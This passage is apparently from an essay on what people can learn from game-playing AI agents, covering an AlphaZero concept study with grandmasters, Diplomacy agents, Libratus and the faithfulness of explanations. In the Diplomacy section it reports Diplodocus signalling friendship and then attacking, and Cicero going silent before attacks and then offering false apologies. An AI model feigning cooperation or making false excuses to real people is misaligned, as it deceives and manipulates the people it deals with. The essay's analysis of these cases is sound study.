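1. *Can another player learn the concept?* They collected positions that fitted the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
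2. *Is the concept new to people?* They tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then took part. They first solved puzzles without help. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

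| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where "correct" means choosing AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to give up its queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

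Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the error looks too small. The table shows eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles, so the standard error across the 13 concepts, calculated in the usual way, must be at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, with a *p* value of about 0.02 at best.

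A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They ruled it out for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when they trained it on a concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions to provide the same check.

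The lines the grandmasters saw came from the search that AlphaZero uses to choose its moves, so they faithfully record part of its decision. The concepts' weights *v* separate preferred lines from weaker ones, but this doesn't show that AlphaZero relied on the concepts. The researchers wrote their own descriptions of the concepts afterwards and warn that these descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

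This is evidence that people can learn moves from a program, but chess has no negotiation. The bishop move provokes a weakness regardless of what Black thinks of White, while a message that persuades Italy may fail with another player, or with Italy a year later. To test whether people can learn to negotiate from an agent, we could show them its messages and what followed, then have them write messages in new positions and measure how the recipients respond.

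### Learning from Diplodocus and Cicero

Expert Diplomacy players have also learned from agents that never explained themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of AI systems that surprised them. One comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero and played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for no-press Diplomacy.

Diplodocus often gave up provinces that people would consider vital and pushed into ones easier to defend. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, recaptured it later and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra says he now heads for safer areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when he is under attack, instead of defending his home centres first. He credits this with helping him keep up with Diplodocus for a long time in one tournament.

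Zijlstra didn't copy everything he learned. As Germany, Diplodocus built mostly fleets, which left it open to an attack from France that usually never came. He suspects this opening would improve his average result, but he doesn't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game. Counting only the advice he followed would leave out what he learned from this opening.

He also explains what the agents were doing. In one game, Diplodocus was Italy and Zijlstra was Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units to hold their positions, though this had no tactical use. To Zijlstra, it "seemed to be stating" that it wanted to work with him. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

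Zijlstra knows what the orders were and how they affected him, but he can only guess whether Diplodocus meant them as a signal. It may have learned that Austria becomes less hostile after such support, or it may have been copying human players, who often use idle units this way. It may not have planned the attack until Zijlstra left an opening. A developer could replay the position many times, with and without a better use for those units, to see when Diplodocus still gives the support. But whichever explanation is right, the lesson for a human opponent is not to relax because of a few friendly orders.

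Zijlstra, who knows more about how Cicero works, says that once it had decided to attack a player, it often stopped writing to them, because its filters rejected every honest message that would have given the plan away. This is plausible, but the published description doesn't fully support it. The filter for strategic value never removes all the candidate messages, so other filters would have had to reject the rest. After such a silence, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this was "presumably" because people in the training data often did the same.

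Poker and Go players have learned in a similar way. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals even though they received a daily record of every hand it had held. According to Noam Brown, who led its development, the professionals came away planning to use more overbets, bets much larger than the pot. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that linked improvements in human Go play to the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. In each of these games, people had to work out for themselves when the new idea applied.

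### When an unfaithful explanation can teach

An explanation can teach people something even if it didn't cause the move. Shymanski and his colleagues wrote the reasons themselves, so the one about forking the king and rook played no part in choosing the move. But the move did fork them, and a learner can look for forks in other positions. People who saw such reasons did better in the test than people who saw empty ones, though we can't be sure they did better than people who saw no reasons.

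In the same way, a beginner could learn how support works from Austria's claim that it couldn't drive the Russians out of Bohemia alone. But the beginner wouldn't learn that giving support kept Italy's army away from Venice, and might fall for the same request when playing Italy.

Other explanations fit the position in front of the learner but teach the wrong thing. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why one chess move was better than another. The models saw positions that followed each move and had to propose an idea that was true only after the better move. One such idea was "Black has a pawn on d6." It separated the examples correctly but had little to do with why White was better. When White played the better move and then lost its advantage through a later mistake, the pawn was still on d6, so a learner who relied on the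 explanation would think White was still doing well.

Press and Golubev scored each idea on three sets of new positions. One set followed the better move, one followed the weaker move, and one followed the better move and then a mistake. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy across the three sets. Ideas that language models proposed directly averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%, depending on the model. The researchers also had each model propose ideas one at a time and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing explanations from these ideas raised the averages to between 17.4% and 29.6%. The researchers say they were measuring whether an idea carries over to new positions, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

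Expert opinion was only a weak guide to this. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one with the higher score 60.8% of the time (95% interval: 49.8% to 71.5%). When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time. They agreed with the scores more often on pairs where they agreed with one another.

In Diplomacy, the explanation that Austria took Venice because it was empty is easy to remember, and Venice was in fact empty, but a learner could draw the wrong lesson from it. If Austria attacked mainly because Italy's other units were too far away to retaliate, a learner who starts taking every empty centre will soon lose some of them. Likewise, a poker player who learns from Libratus only to bet more will make the same mistake as bad players, who also bet too much. According to Brown, overbets work only in the right situations and with the right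 balance of hands.

A faithful explanation can mislead a learner too. An agent trained against copies of itself may attack because those copies rarely strike back, but human opponents may do so more often. We can test what a learner took from an explanation, faithful or not, by changing the condition that made the move good. For example, we could put an Italian army within reach of an empty Venice and ask the learner whether Austria should still attack.
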